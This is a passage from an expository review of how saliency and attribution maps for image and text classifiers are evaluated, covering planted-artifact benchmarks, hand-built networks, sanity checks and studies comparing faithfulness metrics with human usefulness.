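When experimenters control which features a model can use, they know what a correct attribution looks like and can compare an attribution map with it directly. This avoids most of the problems with perturbation metrics, which require removing pixels and interpreting the change in output. The hard part is making sure that the model uses the planted feature.

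Planting a feature that predicts the label perfectly does not guarantee that a network will use it, because the network may rely on something else that predicts the label equally well. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared attributions between pairs of models whose features were meant to have a known relative importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that a network trained to classify backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if a foreground object also matched the label. They found a similar flaw in a 2020 dataset that gave dogs and birds different backgrounds. A network they trained on it was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. A map that highlighted the animal could therefore have been right, though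 the dataset's creators had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

### Artifacts that a network has to use

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the rest of the image uninformative. In a two-class problem, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is no better than guessing when $r = 0.5$. Next they add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every image that now has the positive label. A network that gets nearly all the test images right must be using the artifact. (With 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 95% correctly is below one in $10^{40}$.)

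A network can also use the absence of an artifact. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the empty top edge is enough to identify the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct region $R$ as every place where an artifact could appear in either class, and compute the share of the attribution inside it:

$$\text{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

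With $r = 0.5$ and a nearly perfect network, the share should be close to 100% however small the region is.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch on photographs of similar bird species. The artifacts they added to the photographs were a text watermark, a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe with altered colours and a stripe with random noise. They used Saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to explain the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

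No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution inside the important regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that gave every pixel the same score would have averaged 40%.

The results varied greatly with the type of artifact. SHAP worked best on watermarks, where its share rose steadily as the network became more accurate during training and as the text became larger. Other combinations of method and artifact showed weak or erratic trends. Zhou and colleagues note that people most need a map for artifacts they can't easily see, and no method was reliable on those.

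Maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, switches off parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't add one. A map for an image without the watermark may therefore mislead people about why the network chose the negative class.

The share of attribution that falls on a small artifact can understate how clearly the map reveals it. If a watermark region covers 5% of an image and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, it receives only about 34% of the attribution, yet a viewer would spot it at once. A low share shows that much of the attribution is in the wrong place, but the map may still reveal the artifact.

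Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ towards 1, which made the birds informative again. They used Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy between the artifact and the rest of the image. For a perfect network, the artifact should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but most other combinations of method and artifact showed no such trend. This result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the Shapley values divide accuracy over a whole dataset, while an attribution map explains one output.

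In a similar experiment, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned one of two labels to each beer review. They changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other, so only the articles predicted the label. They then measured attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of the text and which some researchers treat as attributions. Over 11 training runs, all with accuracy above 97%, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, compared with their 7.9% share of the words. However, the network mixed information between neighbouring words before it computed the weights, so attention to a nearby noun could still have carried information about the article.

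Rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those words alone, did much better and selected mostly articles. They were less reliable when only the articles in one half of a review predicted the label. One type then missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones from the other half, which could mislead a reader about what the classifier used.

### Networks built by hand

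Even a network that has to use a planted region may use only part of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. A test that requires a map to highlight all the planted objects would mark a correct map as incomplete. This is less of a problem for Zhou and colleagues' score, which penalises attribution outside the region but doesn't require a map to fill it.

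Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights themselves. Their main network names the most common colour among coloured patches on a plain background. Its basic component detects a single whole number $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 for the rest. Three such detectors, one each for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognise an exact colour:

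$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. Every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

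Zhang and colleagues count an F1 score of at least 0.5 as a pass. F1 combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution map covers.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | with the background colour as reference | with black as reference |
| Occlusion | with the background colour as reference | with black as reference |
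| LIME | with segments from SAM or Quickshift | with segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| DeepSHAP | if signs don't count | on positive or negative contributions alone |
| Grad-CAM | on positive contributions, against a blurred answer | |

DeepSHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks. The three algorithms in the LIME row divide an image into segments. Grad-CAM has no entry under failures because it isn't designed to show negative contributions.

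Three of the methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion failed when black was used as the reference, even though the true background was a grey that is almost black (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). The right reference is known in this artificial dataset, but ordinary photographs have no uniform background to serve as one, so the same default setting may suit one dataset and not another.

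Zhang and colleagues also used the known answers to check perturbation metrics. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the correct map and compared this ranking with each metric's ranking. One version of the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might to inputs outside its training distribution. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
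|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N is a metric similar to μFidelity. Off-distribution inputs made all three metrics worse and made Insertion useless. But Insertion reached only 0.42 even without such inputs, so they cannot be the only source of disagreement.

### Cutting off parts of the image

Other tests keep a trained network and control which parts of the image can reach an output. In the four-photograph test of Fresz and colleagues, by contrast, every photograph can influence the output. If two photographs show similar dogs, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other's breed, so a map that highlights both may be correct.

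*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) removes this ambiguity with a test called DiFull. The test passes the four photographs through the network's convolutional layers separately and gives each photograph its own classifier. The other three photographs can't affect that classifier's output, so any attribution to them is wrong. Because the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, the test also shows whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class or only what the network used.

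The tests used two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It gives each feature map a single weight, which also applies to the photograph that had no effect. RISE, which relies on random masks, localised well for only about half of the images. Saliency, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect.

Gradient-based methods get those near-perfect scores automatically, because the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. When Rao and colleagues left all the photographs connected to the output, the same methods assigned almost as much positive attribution outside the target photograph as inside it. DiFull also doesn't test whether an attribution map highlights the right details within a photograph.

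Rao and colleagues then found that much of the apparent gap between methods comes from where people apply them. Because Grad-CAM usually works from the last convolutional layer, it explains only the last part of the network, which is easier than going back to the pixels, and it uses feature maps that already respond to whole objects. To compare the two fairly, Rao and colleagues split the network in two:

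$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

They treated the output of the first part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, as the input to be explained. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input located the target photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. At early layers, Grad-CAM did badly.

Blurring the pixel maps had a similar effect. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with a wide blur located the target better than Grad-CAM did at its usual layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images from 0.34 to 0.80. However, the widest blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels in photographs 224 pixels wide. A map that coarse can show which photograph matters but not which small detail within it.

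The effect of blurring also depended on the network's design. Blurring helped Gradient × Input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization scrambles the signs of the contributions, so averaging neighbouring pixels no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

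*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and found the same effect of the layer. It also added layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well at every layer with one set of propagation rules, though its results depended heavily on the rules. Grad-CAM's lead in a user study such as the one on huskies and wolves may therefore be due as much to the layer as to the formula.

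### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement, that a map should change when the network does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the original. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network or learn how images relate to labels.

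Saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The Guided Backprop maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The results for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. In maps of a bird, the outline stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map remained high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

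That resemblance doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong. Suppose a linear model with weights 3, 1 and 2 receives the input $(0, 1, 10)$. Gradient × Input gives 0, 1 and 20. With random weights of −1, −2 and 1.5, it gives 0, −2 and 15. The order by absolute size is the same, yet both sets of attributions correctly divide their model's output among the features. The input values dominate the result in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues explain their maps the same way, especially those for digits on an empty background. But a person who looks only at the outline could mistake a map of an untrained network for a sensible explanation.

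Randomizing only the top layers also leaves lower filters that respond to the bird, so a map that outlines the bird may correctly describe what passes through the partly random network. A method can pass both tests and still be wrong. Saliency passed both, but it did not reliably highlight the artifacts that Zhou and colleagues planted.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

In practice, people often want a map to reveal a problem they don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue marked one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

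A network counted as relying on a cue if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the marked class when the cue was added to images the network had assigned to other classes. It counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then scored each attribution map on its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. Identical images score 1. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

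| Images and cue | Network | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag | normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, tag | relies on it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag | normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur | relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Dogs, blur | relies on it | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

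All four methods found the tag much better than the blur. On the dog dataset, however, Saliency matched the ideal map for the tag slightly better for a normal network, which ignored the tag, than for one that relied on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network depended on it. The gap between the two networks was wider on the hand dataset, so Saliency gave a clearer sign of reliance on the tag there.

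Guided Backprop was the best at finding the tag, although its maps had barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. It also gave the most false alarms. Both results make sense if the method highlights conspicuous edges whether or not the network uses them.

The blur results are less certain than they appear in the table. An appendix to the paper also lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, under an undefined label that seems to refer to the same comparison. Blur and the tag also differ in size as well as visibility. Blur covers most of the background, so a map made of scattered bright points will look unlike the ideal map even if all the points are in the right area. Zhou and colleagues likewise found large differences between artifacts, but neither experiment separates the effect of how visible a cue is from the effect of how much of the image it covers.

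For unknown cues, Adebayo and colleagues considered a developer who has only images without the cue. They compared maps of such images from normal and cue-reliant networks, reasoning that if the maps look alike, the developer won't notice the problem from them. For the tag on the hands, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. On their scale, the first three values mean that the maps differed considerably. But maps from two normal networks trained from different random starts may differ just as much, and a developer usually has only one network. The maps also can't highlight the tag, because it isn't in these images.

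A cue is easier to discover if it appears in the images people study. The participants who learned to predict the husky and wolf classifier's output didn't know that the background mattered, but they could see snow in the images. A rare tag, by contrast, may never appear in a small sample.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model, and some knew that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. For classifiers that relied on such a cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people knew about possible cues.

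Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective because people didn't reject the faulty classifier. That is a strict standard, since people who didn't know about possible cues still gave significantly lower ratings with the maps than without them. The only group with a median rating below 3 knew about possible cues and used TCAV. This method measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses, so the user must already suspect a cue to test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation for detecting unknown cues and argues that some may be effective.

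### Are planted features like natural ones?

One objection to these experiments is that a watermark differs from the features that networks learn from ordinary photographs. It has sharp edges, appears in a known region and may predict the label perfectly. In ordinary photographs, the evidence for a label may be spread across several features, such as an animal's fur and shape. In the bird experiments with $r = 0.5$, the networks did not need to learn the difference between the species, so the results can't show how well a map would explain that difference.

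Hand-built networks are even more unusual. In Zhang and colleagues' network, each colour detector's response forms a narrow spike between whole-number colour values, and every relevant pixel sits exactly at the peak. The slope at the peak depends on a programming convention, so gradients could be less informative than in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one and that they tested only image networks without attention layers. DiFull's separate classifiers are also unusual, though Rao and colleagues got similar results with a version that cut fewer connections.

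Zhang and colleagues reply that if a method fails when the correct answer is simple and known, it can't be trusted on harder cases. One such failure refutes a claim that the method works for every network. But neither failing nor passing such a test establishes whether the method works on most natural datasets.

Networks in use rely on artifacts like the planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network that used the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. This check is most informative if the planted feature resembles the suspected problem, since a method that finds a watermark may still miss a blur. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features, which would be closer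 to the differences between real species.

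## Does low faithfulness explain the failures?

A natural explanation for the fox result is that the attribution maps misdescribed the network. Common attribution methods can miss the feature a network relies on, as Zhou and colleagues found with planted artifacts, and people can't learn a rule from a map that points somewhere else. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A map with low faithfulness teaches people a wrong rule for the classifier, or no rule at all.
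2. People who have learned a wrong rule predict the classifier's outputs badly.
3. The maps of the foxes were less faithful than the maps of the wolves and the leaves.
4. Therefore low faithfulness explains why the maps failed on the foxes.

Even if unfaithful maps always mislead people, faithful maps might also fail for other reasons, so step 3 needs its own evidence. If step 3 is false, low faithfulness doesn't explain the failure on the foxes, although it could still cause failures elsewhere.

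Steps 1 and 2 also have exceptions. People can ignore a bad map and learn from the images and predictions alone, as the people without maps did on the leaves. They can also predict correctly using a wrong rule. If a leaf classifier uses the veins and a participant uses the edge of the leaf, their answers will agree whenever both features identify the plant family.

### Utility against three faithfulness scores

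Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by computing Deletion for all six methods on all three datasets. They plotted 1 − Deletion against utility, with higher values of 1 − Deletion meaning more faithful maps. If low faithfulness explained the failure, the six points for the foxes should have clustered at low values of 1 − Deletion.

Low faithfulness did not explain the failures. The faithfulness scores did not distinguish the fox dataset from the wolf and leaf datasets. On those two, some of the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores. Insertion and μFidelity predicted utility no better than Deletion did.

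Colin and colleagues describe the relation between faithfulness and utility as weak and possibly negative. They warn that focusing too much on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness. But they report no correlation coefficient for any of the three metrics, so readers have to judge the strength of the relation from scatter plots.

The plots also don't fully support the warning. The six methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so comparing them can't show what would happen if one of them were made more faithful. For example, Deletion tends to favour sharp maps, while the two most useful methods on the wolves, Grad-CAM and Occlusion, produce coarse ones. That preference could produce a negative relation with utility even if all the maps were equally faithful. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Insertion tends to favour coarse maps and did not predict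 utility either.

With only six methods, a correlation also has to exceed 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On the leaves, the utility scores are too close together to rank. Each condition produced about 630 predictions. Even if they were all independent, the standard error of the difference in utility between two methods would be about 0.03. That is as large as the whole range of the top five methods, so their order could easily be due to chance, which no metric can predict.

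Measurement error weakens any correlation in a known way. If $r$ is the true correlation, the correlation one expects to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho_F\,\rho_U}$$

where $\rho_F$ and $\rho_U$ are the reliabilities of the faithfulness and utility scores, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not error. With reliabilities of 0.5, even a perfect relation would show up as a correlation of only 0.5. The wolves offer a better test than the leaves, because utility varied much more there. A strong positive relation would have been easier to see.

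### Can the fox scores be compared with the others?

Colin and colleagues used a different network for each dataset, and raw faithfulness scores depend on the network as well as on the attributions. Two effects of the network could have made the fox maps look more faithful than they were.

The number of classes affects Deletion scores. In its original form, Deletion tracks the probability of the predicted class until the whole image is black. Even then, a classifier with only two classes, such as husky and wolf, must give them probabilities that add up to 1. If it predicted each class for half of the original images, the final probabilities of the predicted classes average exactly 0.5. The network for the foxes was a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, so its probability for either fox can fall almost to zero. This tends to make the area under the curve smaller, which counts as a better score,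 regardless of the quality of the attributions.

The other effect comes from the network's confidence. Suppose that removing pixels lowers the probability by the same proportion at each step for two images, but the network starts out more confident on one of them. If $c$ is the initial probability and $g(t)$ is the fraction that remains after removing a share $t$ of the pixels, then

$$\text{Deletion} = c\int_0^1 g(t)\,dt$$

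With an integral of 0.3, an initial probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.285 and one of 0.6 gives 0.18, so the less confident prediction appears to have the more faithful map. The network often confused the two foxes, so it was plausibly less confident on them than on an easier pair of classes.

The raw scores could therefore have hidden a real lack of faithfulness on the foxes. Scoring each map against the best and worst possible rankings, as Edin and colleagues do for text, would remove most of these differences in scale.

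The faithfulness score also has to be for the class the network predicted, because participants had to predict the network's output. Poolpol and colleagues point out that results can depend on whether a test tracks the network's confidence in that class or in the true class. These classes differ for half of the fox images that participants saw.

A good score also doesn't guarantee a faithful map. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, an attribution that Poppi and colleagues designed to be plainly incorrect but that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. Some methods may likewise have scored well on the wolves because they suited the metric. Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that these metrics favour methods that use the same replacement value as the test. In their experiment, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both used zero,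 the value that Deletion usually substitutes for removed pixels.

### Choosing a method, a dataset or an image

A developer might use faithfulness scores to choose a method for a given dataset, to predict whether maps will help on a new dataset, or to decide whether to rely on the map for one image. A single plot of all methods and datasets can be misleading for each of these uses. The following invented scores for three methods on two datasets show why.

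| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, faithfulness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dataset A, utility | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dataset B, faithfulness | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dataset B, utility | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Within each dataset, the correlation between faithfulness and utility is 1, so the developer should pick the method with the highest faithfulness score. Across all six points, the correlation is −0.54, which suggests the opposite. The sign changes because every method has a higher faithfulness score and lower utility on dataset B, perhaps only because dataset B has a different network.

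The useful evidence for choosing a method therefore comes from comparing methods within the wolf dataset and within the leaf dataset. Some methods with high faithfulness scores were among the least useful in these comparisons. This is a counterexample to the practice of picking the method with the highest faithfulness score, though it comes from two datasets, and only the wolf dataset showed clear differences between methods.

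The plot has 18 points, but for predicting where maps will help, they amount to little more than three, one for each dataset. If faithfulness were unrelated to utility, a method's three faithfulness scores would have a one-in-six chance of matching the order of its three utility scores. The six methods share the same images, networks and no-explanation groups, so they are not independent tests. The purpose of the explanations also changed from one dataset to the next.

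Utility scores are also hard to compare across datasets. *ConSim* (2025), which evaluates concept-based explanations with language models in place of human participants, reports its results separately for each dataset because accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes. All three experiments of Colin and colleagues avoided that problem by having two possible answers. But their utility score divides by the accuracy of people without maps, so the maximum score depends on how well those people did. On the leaves they averaged about 75%, so utility could not have exceeded 1.33 even if people with maps had made no mistakes. On the wolves the maximum was 1.62.

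Participants' accuracy reflects all the maps they had studied, so the experiment doesn't measure the utility of any single map and can't be used to decide which ones to rely on. Nguyen and colleagues compared scores with human accuracy image by image and found weak correlations at best, but their scores measured overlap with annotators' boxes instead of faithfulness.

### Is faithfulness necessary or sufficient?

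An explanation can be perfectly faithful without being useful. For example, a full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but a person would learn nothing from reading it (a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights).

Being easy to learn from is not sufficient either. At the other extreme, a map that always highlights the animal in the wolf photographs is easy to read and suggests the simple rule that the classifier recognises wolves by how they look. The classifier actually uses the background, so someone who followed this rule would predict only half of the selected images correctly.

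Colin and colleagues infer that completeness trades off against understandability, and that the most useful explanations lie in between. The two extremes don't show that ordinary attribution maps face this trade-off. For the wolf classifier, a map that highlights only the snow could be both more faithful and easier to read than one with speckles all over the image.

The control maps did not depend on the classifier, so they give some evidence on whether faithfulness is necessary. People who saw these maps were 3 percentage points less accurate on the wolves and 1.5 points more accurate on the leaves than people who saw no maps. The control maps brought no clear benefit, but they did little harm, so step 1 of the argument is too strong if it means that people always adopt the rule a bad map suggests.

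A map could still help by luck. Suppose a botanist marks the veins on each leaf without seeing the classifier, and the classifier happens to use the veins. People who study those marks will learn the classifier's rule. They need correct information about the rule, whether or not it comes from the network.

People may also need much less precision than a high faithfulness score requires. If the rule is "snow means wolf", a map that covers the snow but ranks its pixels in the wrong order could do badly on Deletion, yet people could still learn the rule from it. In practice, a map probably needs some accuracy about the rule, but it doesn't need a high score on a particular metric.

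This analysis depends on treating faithfulness and utility as separate properties, which not everyone does. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a view that simulatability, the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations, is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. If so, low utility would be a kind of low faithfulness, and low faithfulness could not explain it. The paper itself avoids this circularity by using simulatability as a measure of usefulness.

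*Less is More* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that attributions should be evaluated "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics" because their purpose is to identify which inputs influenced a decision. That is reasonable if the only goal is to describe the model, since people's reactions to an attribution map are poor evidence of its accuracy. But the paper's metrics include Deletion and Insertion, which measure accuracy only very indirectly. Even a perfect faithfulness metric wouldn't show whether anyone can use the map.

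### Other comparisons with human performance

Müller reviewed 68 user studies, 14 of which compared human performance with automated metrics, and concludes that the two typically diverge. For faithfulness metrics, however, she cites only four publications, including one by Colin and colleagues and one of her own, so the evidence comes from a small number of experiments.

Another of the four is an earlier version of the experiment by Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*. They used photographs of angry and happy faces and a network that recognises emotional expressions. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels using the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation or Guided Backprop, and hid all but the highest-ranked ones. The visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60%. At each step, 62 people on Amazon Mechanical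 Turk said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they weren't sure.

People did best with Guided Backprop, slightly worse with relevance propagation and worst with the gradient. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked photographs to the network and scored each method by how well the network still classified them, which resembles an Insertion test. On this test, the methods did not differ significantly for most mask sizes, and the gradient sometimes came first.

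The paper concludes that automated metrics do not reflect what helps people. Its experiment gives limited support for this, because participants had to recognise an emotion, not predict the network's output. Guided Backprop tends to preserve edges whether or not the network uses them, and a face is easier to recognise from its edges than from scattered pixels. People's ranking may therefore reflect how legible the masked photographs were. The difference in stability is also partly due to sample size, because with only ten photographs, 62 people gave hundreds of answers for each method at each mask size, while the network gave ten.

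In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) did find a moderate correlation for text classifiers between automatic scores based on deleting words and an evaluation by crowd workers. The workers saw a text with its most relevant words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. Other factors also affected their answers.

The task may explain part of the difference from the image experiments. Nguyen's workers could see the highlights while they guessed, so a worker who saw "dreadful" highlighted could guess "negative" without having learned anything about how the classifier treats other reviews. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test to rule out this kind of shortcut. In Nguyen's task, highlighting the words most closely tied to the label improves both the word-deletion score and the workers' guesses.

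Highlighting high-scoring words does not always help, even with text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned the highest-ranked evidence into short verbal explanations and measured how much they helped a language model predict another model's outputs. Among the attribution-based explanations, whole sentences helped most. Single words made almost no difference or lowered accuracy, probably because they lacked context. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose helped very little. The predictor was a language model, so the result may not carry over to people.

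Some studies deliberately varied the quality of the maps. According to Müller, distorted maps usually did not lower human performance. But these studies mostly tested whether the maps matched human expectations, so the result is not direct evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter. Many of them defined a low-quality map as one that highlights areas people consider irrelevant, and they often produced such maps by training a network on a misleading correlation so that it relied on the background. A map that highlights the background may be entirely faithful to such a network.

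Wrong maps can do harm when people rely on them to find something. Müller describes an experiment of her own in which people inspected images for defects with the help of simulated highlights. People given misplaced highlights performed worse than people given none, and misplaced highlights lowered performance more than any other kind of error in the system.

The most direct evidence comes from a 200-participant time-series experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. The experimenters knew how correct each heatmap was without a perturbation metric, and because the inputs were artificial, participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. Some differences in correctness did not lead to differences in how well participants predicted the classifier's output.

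That result fits the idea that people need heatmaps accurate enough to find the rule but gain little from further accuracy. It doesn't show how accurate heatmaps of photographs need to be. Even the least correct heatmaps overlapped the relevant stretch by 55%, so the experiment did not test heatmaps that highlighted only irrelevant parts.

### What remains of the explanation

The results of Colin and colleagues show that raw Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity scores don't reliably identify the most useful method or the datasets on which maps will help. The fox maps may still have been unfaithful, because the scores come from different networks and may not track faithfulness. The results also don't establish that faithfulness and usefulness conflict.

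*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the researchers behind the experiment, offers two other hypotheses for the failures in complex cases. The networks may reason too differently from people, in which case the remedy is to change the networks, or attribution maps may not reveal enough information. Either could be true even if every map were perfectly faithful, but neither rules out low faithfulness as a further cause.

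A better test would vary the correctness of the maps and the dataset separately. Experimenters could plant a feature that the network has to use, confirm that the network uses it, and randomly give each person correct maps, maps with a known amount of error, or no maps. They would hide the maps when people make their predictions, and repeat the experiment on many datasets with the same kind of network and the same task. If correct maps still failed on some datasets, low faithfulness could not explain those failures.

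Testing whether faithfulness scores predict which datasets benefit would require far more than three datasets. About 20 are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one dataset at about $50, so testing one method and a no-explanation group on 20 datasets would cost roughly $2,000.

Language models would be cheaper still than human participants, and researchers increasingly use them because human studies are hard to scale. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator predicts the classifier's output correctly without using the map, its success does not show whether the map would help a person.

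## Coarse and fine features, and knowing where without knowing what

An accurate attribution map can still fail to teach people how a classifier works. The map may be too intricate to learn from, its resolution may not suit the feature the network uses, or people may need to know more than where the feature is. Colin and colleagues considered all three explanations after faithfulness scores did not explain their fox result.

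### Maps that are too intricate

One smooth bright region is easy to take in, while thousands of scattered points are not. The ideal measure of this difference would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the map $m$:

$$K(m) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = m\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. No algorithm can compute this quantity in general, so Colin and colleagues approximated it by compressing each map as a JPEG. JPEG needs little data where brightness changes smoothly and much more where the image is speckled. Earlier work found that Kolmogorov complexity correlates well with people's ratings of how complex natural photographs look, though this may not hold for heatmaps.

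On the huskies and wolves, simpler maps were much more useful, and Grad-CAM, the most useful method, produced the simplest ones. The results for the leaves were inconclusive. The maps did not help on the foxes, but they were not significantly more complex than those for the other two datasets, so complexity, at least as measured by JPEG compression, cannot explain the failure.

The result on the wolves is also hard to interpret, because complexity and resolution go together in these six methods. Grad-CAM interpolates a small grid, which gives a smooth picture that compresses well whatever the network does. A method that scores every pixel tends to produce a bigger file. People may have learned more from Grad-CAM because its maps were simple, or because broad regions suited a classifier that relied on the background. (A blank map would be simpler than any of them and would teach people nothing.)

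### Matching the map to the size of the feature

Saliency ranked higher on the leaves than on the wolves, while Grad-CAM ranked lower. Colin and colleagues suggest this happened because the wolf classifier used a coarse feature, the background, and the leaf classifier seemed to use fine ones, such as the veins.

Saliency does badly on coarse features because the gradient can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Saliency often breaks a large important region into many small patches. Such a map makes it hard to tell whether the classifier responds to the snow as a whole or to some combination of details in it. SmoothGrad averages out much of this noise, and it helped significantly on the wolves. On the leaves there were no large regions to break up, and SmoothGrad was no better than Saliency.

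Grad-CAM and Occlusion have the opposite problem. In a typical network that takes images 224 pixels wide, the last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. An Occlusion patch a tenth of the image wide covers about 22 by 22 pixels. Neither method can trace a vein a few pixels across. Colin and colleagues think people given these coarse maps needed more time to notice the fine features of the leaves.

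Their scores support this for Occlusion but hardly for Grad-CAM. After five leaf images, people with Saliency maps were right 83.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for Occlusion and 81.9% for Grad-CAM. Saliency had a clear lead over Grad-CAM only in the second session, and both groups scored 82.4% in the third. Gradient × Input also fits poorly, since its maps are as fine as those of Saliency but it had the lowest utility on the leaves.

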